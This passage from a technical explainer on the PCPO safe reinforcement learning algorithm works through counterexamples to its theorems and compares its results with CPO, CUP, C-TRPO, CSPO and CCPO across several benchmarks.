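Return to the policy exactly at its limit, with *g* = (1, 1), *a* = (1, 2), δ = 0.1 and *b* = 0. The largest eigenvalue of *H* is 1, as the theorem requires. The reward step is (0.2, 0.8), as before, and exceeds the limit by 1.8. The L2 projection subtracts (1.8/5) × (1, 2) = (0.36, 0.72), leaving

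$$\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k=(-0.16,\;0.08).$$

For a linear reward the gradient is constant, so *M* is 0 and the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 5 × 0.032 = 0.16. But the update changes the reward by −0.16 + 0.08 = −0.08.

The proof correctly shows that $g^TH^{-1}(\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k)$ is at least 0.16 here. It then uses this weighted sum as a lower bound on the plain sum, $g^T(\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k)$, on the grounds that no eigenvalue exceeds 1. But dividing a gain by an eigenvalue below 1 enlarges it, so the weighted sum can overstate the true gain. Here the first parameter contributes a loss of 0.16 and the second a gain of 0.08. The weighting leaves the loss unchanged but multiplies the gain by 4, which turns a net loss of 0.08 into an apparent gain of 0.16. The corresponding inequality for the KL projection does not rely on this step. It requires the current policy to be feasible,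 and in this example it holds with equality, at 0.047.

### The rule for choosing a projection

Yang and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from these inequalities. The L2 projection improves the reward when the condition number of *H*, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, is below $2\|g\|^2/(M^2\delta)$. They suggest monitoring the eigenvalues to decide which projection to use.

The rule doesn't follow, even if one accepts the L2 inequality. The derivation requires *c* < 2/*M*, which leads to a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue of $H^{-1}$. That eigenvalue is the reciprocal of the smallest eigenvalue of *H*, but the appendix treats the two as equal. For $H=\mathrm{diag}(1,\tfrac14)$, they are 4 and ¼. Correcting the error gives an upper bound on the smallest eigenvalue of *H*, which does not keep the condition number low.

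A numerical example confirms this. With $H=\mathrm{diag}(1,\tfrac1{100})$, *g* = (1, 1), δ = 0.1 and *M* = 1, the factor *c* is 0.045, which is below 2. The rule then requires a condition number under 40, but here it is 100. The choice between the projections therefore has to be made by experiment.

No one appears to have published a correction, and OmniSafe's documentation reprints all three theorems unchanged, including the inverted eigenvalue. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2020) is the closest to a revision. In it, PCPO's inventors introduced SPACE, which adds to PCPO a projection towards an existing policy, such as a human demonstration. Their analysis correctly relates the eigenvalues of a matrix to those of its inverse, and again gives each projection its own stopping condition. It also proves that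 there are step sizes with which SPACE reaches an approximate stopping point, with tolerance ε, in a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. In comparing SPACE with PCPO, the paper presents this as an extension and mentions no error in the earlier theorems.

### What the bounds assume

All these results concern idealised versions of the update. The proofs of Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 require the set of permitted policies to be convex. If a policy could assign any probabilities to actions, the policies within the surrogate cost limit would form a convex set, because the surrogate cost is linear in those probabilities. But the policies that a particular neural network can represent form a curved subset of all possible policies, so the permitted set may not be convex.

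The theorems also assume an exact projection, while the algorithm uses a linear approximation of the constraint. In a paper on CUP, a later two-step method, Yang, Ji and colleagues object that neither CPO nor PCPO comes with a theory of the resulting error. The one-state problem illustrates its size. Let the probability of the costly action be $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, start at *p* = 0.6 and set the limit at 0.1. The slope of the cost is *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.24 and the violation is 0.5, so the projection lowers θ by 0.5/0.24, from 0.405 to −1.678. The new policy has *p* = 0.157, more than 50% above the limit, although the theorem allows no overshoot at γ = 0. This happens even though the permitted set is convex and every estimate is exact, and a smaller δ wouldn't help. CUP avoids the linear approximation, but its reward bound, as stated, doesn't require the current policy to be feasible, and the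 earlier one-state example contradicts that bound too.

The theorems assume that *g*, *a*, *H* and *b* are known, but PCPO estimates them from a batch of episodes. In Grid, the traffic-light task, a batch of 10,000 time steps contains 25 full episodes of 400 steps, so PCPO estimates how far the policy is over its limit from about 25 episode cost totals. The limit in Grid is zero, so any policy that ever incurs a cost is infeasible and falls under Theorem 3.2.

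## How has PCPO performed, and what did later methods change?

The evidence for PCPO comes from experiments, because the theorems give no useful limit on the violations in a real run. In 2020, its inventors found that it violated constraints much less than CPO and earned more reward. Other groups later tested it with a much larger trust region and found that it was not consistently safer and often earned less reward.

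### The 2020 experiments

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on six tasks. Four were the Circle and Gather tasks from the CPO paper, each run with a point-shaped robot and with a four-legged ant. In Gather, the robot earns reward for collecting green apples and must limit how much red fruit it collects. The limit for the point robot was an average of 0.1 red fruit per episode, or one in every ten episodes.

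The other two tasks are traffic simulations with a cost limit of zero. In Grid, the policy controls the traffic lights in a network of streets. It earns reward for letting many cars through and incurs a cost when a light stays red for more than 7 seconds. In Bottleneck, it controls a group of autonomous vehicles where lanes merge and incurs a cost when human-driven vehicles move slowly for more than 10 seconds.

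The experiments compared PCPO with CPO, a Lagrangian method, a fixed penalty, and TRPO, which ignores the cost and so shows how much reward is available. Each method ran five times on each task with δ = 0.0001. The published charts include the Lagrangian method and the fixed penalty for the point robot but not for the other four tasks.

PCPO averaged over 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15 percent more reward than the existing methods. The largest gaps were with CPO, which PCPO matched in reward gain with 66 times less violation in Point Circle and 15 times less in Point Gather. These two figures use the cost accumulated over training, so a method that starts over the limit and returns slowly does badly even if its final policy is just as safe.

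PCPO also outperformed CPO in two harder versions of the experiments. In one, Yang and colleagues set the limit to zero and shrank the safe area. In the other, they cut the data for each update to 1 percent of the original amount, or 500 time steps. With less data, reward and cost fluctuated more, but PCPO still did better than CPO on both.

### KL projection against L2 projection

The KL projection gave steadier reward than the L2 projection on all six tasks, and reward under the L2 projection fluctuated in three of them. The KL projection did better on constraint violations in the two point-robot tasks, while the L2 projection did better in the other four, where the policy has many more inputs.

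Yang and colleagues attribute this to the Fisher matrix *H*, which is harder to estimate in larger problems. The KL correction depends on this estimate, while the L2 correction doesn't use *H*. The worst case was Grid, where the KL version violated the constraint more than TRPO did. The theoretical bounds on cost cover only the KL projection, yet that was the less safe version on the larger tasks.

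The L2 projection also had problems with the tighter limits, where its cost varied widely in Point Circle and it converged to a policy with poor reward in Point Gather.

### The effect of a small δ

Using the same δ of 0.0001 for both methods favoured PCPO. As the earlier example showed, this value makes CPO's recovery about ten times slower than at its usual setting but barely slows PCPO's. A fairer test would have tuned δ separately for each method.

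The small δ may also explain part of the difference in reward. CPO doesn't use the reward while recovering from a constraint violation, so if recovery takes ten times as many updates, fewer are left for learning the task. The formulas alone give no reason to expect a higher reward from PCPO, since its step is shorter than CPO's when the policy is at its constraint limit.

The lack of cost shaping, CPO's optional safety margin, is a smaller concern, since CPO had stayed close to the limit without it.

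### GUARD

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested eight algorithms, including PCPO, CPO and TRPO, on a much wider range of robots and tasks. It reports results for 45 combinations, each averaged over two runs. The robots include arms, a drone and a humanoid. The tasks are to reach a goal, push a ball, chase moving targets or defend an area. The robot must avoid eight hazards, which either stay still or drift towards it (“ghosts”).

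Two settings make this a useful check on the 2020 results. The trust region was 200 times as large (δ = 0.02), so it did not artificially slow CPO's recovery. The cost limit was zero, so any policy that ever touched a hazard exceeded it, which is the situation PCPO was designed for. PCPO ran without a line search, as published, and CPO ran with one.

CPO earned more reward than PCPO in 32 of the 45 combinations and had the lower final cost in 25. CPO was better on both measures in 19 combinations, and PCPO was in 7. With only two runs each, many of these differences may be due to chance, but a 3.5-fold safety advantage for PCPO should have been visible.

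Individual results varied widely. When a three-jointed arm had to reach goals among ghosts, PCPO earned a reward of 126 to CPO's 115, and its cost was 10.2 to CPO's 15.2. When a two-legged walker had the same task, PCPO earned 44 to CPO's 60 at nearly the same cost. The pattern was clearest with the drone, where PCPO earned less than CPO in all five combinations and had a lower cost in four. With stationary hazards and a goal to reach, for example, PCPO's cost was 0.23 to CPO's 1.02, but its reward was only 5.0 to CPO's 18.4. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the projection can trade reward for safety in some tasks, but often makes behaviour slightly less safe.

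PCPO's average cost did not reach the target of zero in any combination. In more than half of them, the final policy still had a cost between 6 and 11 per episode. In the linear model, PCPO removes the whole violation in one update, but here a violation remained after at least 200. Zero cost may be unattainable for a robot that has to cross a field of hazards with partly random actions. Even so, a Lagrangian version of TRPO had a lower cost than PCPO in 39 combinations, though usually with less reward. PCPO's final cost was higher than plain TRPO's in 9 combinations, so its failure in Grid was not an isolated case.

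### PCPO with a line search

Belouadah and colleagues ran PCPO as one of eleven baselines for their method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO). They used OmniSafe's version, which adds a line search, and allowed PCPO and CPO 15 backtracking steps each. Both methods used δ = 0.01 and the same amount of data.

The table shows four of the paper's nine tasks. Each cell gives the reward, with the cost in brackets. The cost limit is 25. Each figure is the average of the middle half of the values from the last 100 updates of five runs. PPO-Lagrangian is a Lagrangian version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO that doesn't use the Fisher matrix. C-TRPO is a newer trust region method.

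| Task | PCPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,729 (18.5) | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,043 (18.0) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Humanoid | 4,706 (14.7) | 6,213 (18.3) | 6,415 (25.5) | 5,451 (15.9) | 6,497 (18.0) |
| Hopper | 1,113 (22.5) | 1,639 (28.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,597 (23.2) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| PointGoal | 19.8 (27.1) | 22.6 (26.9) | 21.8 (22.0) | 19.3 (24.8) | 23.8 (23.7) |

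PCPO earned 12 to 43 percent less reward than CPO across the four tasks. Both methods stayed within the limit on Ant and Humanoid. Only PCPO did on Hopper, but its reward varied so much between runs that the reward gap there is uncertain. Both slightly exceeded the limit on PointGoal, where a point robot drives to goals while avoiding unsafe areas. The researchers had an interest in CSPO scoring well and chose one of its settings separately for each family of tasks, but they had no obvious interest in whether PCPO or CPO did better.

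The update formulas suggest a reason for PCPO's low reward. A line search that enforces the KL limit shortens PCPO's long corrections but does not lengthen its short reward steps near the cost limit. These steps are shortest when reward and cost rise together, as they can in Ant, Humanoid and Hopper, where the robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost for moving too fast. PCPO also finished Ant and Humanoid well below the cost limit, so slow learning seems a likelier cause of its low reward than a lack of room to improve. Running PCPO with a larger KL limit δ would test this explanation, but the CSPO experiments used only one value.

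These experiments also give little evidence of how fast PCPO recovers from a violation. Belouadah and colleagues measured how many updates a method needs to return within the limit, but their table of recovery times covers only CSPO and five other first-order methods, not PCPO or CPO.

### What later methods changed

The first extension of PCPO was SPACE, by the same researchers. It adds a projection towards an existing policy, between the reward step and the projection onto the cost limit. The existing policy doesn't have to meet the limit, because the last projection still corrects for the cost. The added projection can speed up learning when the existing policy is decent, but SPACE handles the limit the same way PCPO does.

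First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS), from 2020, dropped the Fisher matrix. It starts from the same problem as CPO but first solves it as if the policy could assign any probabilities to actions. Belouadah and colleagues describe the solution as multiplying each action's current probability by a factor that grows with its reward advantage and shrinks with its cost advantage. FOCOPS then trains the neural network to match this ideal policy. This step is also a projection, but onto the policies the network can represent rather than those that meet the cost limit.

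Constrained Update Projection (CUP), from 2022, is closer to PCPO. It keeps the two steps, but carries them out with ordinary gradient training and replaces the trust region with a penalty on KL divergence. It also adds a multiple of the KL divergence to the predicted cost before comparing the total with the limit. Policies further from the current one, where the surrogate is less reliable, therefore need a larger safety margin. PCPO has no such margin, even when its correction is large.

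Neither method is reliably safer in practice. In the CSPO experiments, CUP ended slightly over the limit on Ant, with a cost of 26.6, and FOCOPS reached a cost of 30.8 on PointGoal. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, however, FOCOPS met the limit and earned a reward of 2,871, compared with 2,008 for CSPO.

C-TRPO, from 2025, reshapes the trust region so that it contains only policies that meet the cost limit. It does this by adding a term to the KL divergence that acts as a barrier at the limit. As long as the estimates are accurate, the reward step then needs no correction. If the current policy is already over the limit, C-TRPO switches to a step that only lowers the cost within an ordinary trust region. This is essentially CPO's recovery step, which PCPO was meant to replace. In the table above, C-TRPO earned much more reward than PCPO on the three walking and running tasks, and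 was the only one of the three trust region methods to meet the limit on all four tasks.

CSPO returns to the Lagrangian approach but borrows a piece of geometry that PCPO also uses. Belouadah and colleagues start from the shortest change in parameters that would bring an infeasible policy back to the approximated limit, and take a fraction α of it:

$$-\alpha\,\frac{b}{a^{T}a}\,a .$$

With α = 1, this is the correction that PCPO's L2 projection would make if there were no reward step. CSPO applies it indirectly, by adding a penalty to the training objective whose gradient produces the correction. This has the same effect as raising the Lagrangian weight from λ to $\lambda+\alpha b/(a^{T}a)$ as soon as the policy exceeds the limit, then removing the increase when the policy is feasible again. Dividing by $a^{T}a$ makes the increase smaller where the cost changes steeply with the parameters,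 which reduces overshooting.

This shortened recovery on all nine tasks compared with PPO-Lagrangian, a plain Lagrangian method. On Ant, CSPO took an average of 5.2 updates to return within the limit, against 14.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty without adjusting it to the steepness of the cost, recovered faster than CSPO on three of the nine tasks.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) introduces CCPO, which projects gradients instead of policies. CCPO also replaces the usual total cost with a learned measure of the risk of future violations. When the direction that raises the reward conflicts with the one that lowers the risk, CCPO removes the part of each that opposes the other, then combines what is left.

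In the earlier two-parameter example, with the cost standing in for the risk, the reward gradient is (1, 1) and the direction that lowers the cost fastest is (−1, −2). Removing the part of each that opposes the other leaves (0.4, −0.2), which raises the reward without changing the cost, and (0.5, −0.5), which lowers the cost without changing the reward. Any combination of the two with positive weights raises the reward and lowers the cost. In the same example, PCPO's update from a policy far over its limit lowered the predicted reward by 2.07.

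The drawback is slower recovery, because the direction (0.5, −0.5) lowers the cost by only 0.71 per unit of distance, compared with 2.24 for the direct route. Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step, each update that faces such a conflict raises reward and lowers risk, and that risk reaches a prescribed low level within a bounded number of updates. In an emergency-braking problem simple enough to have a known optimum, CCPO stayed feasible in every state they tested and came within 1.05 percent of that optimum on average.
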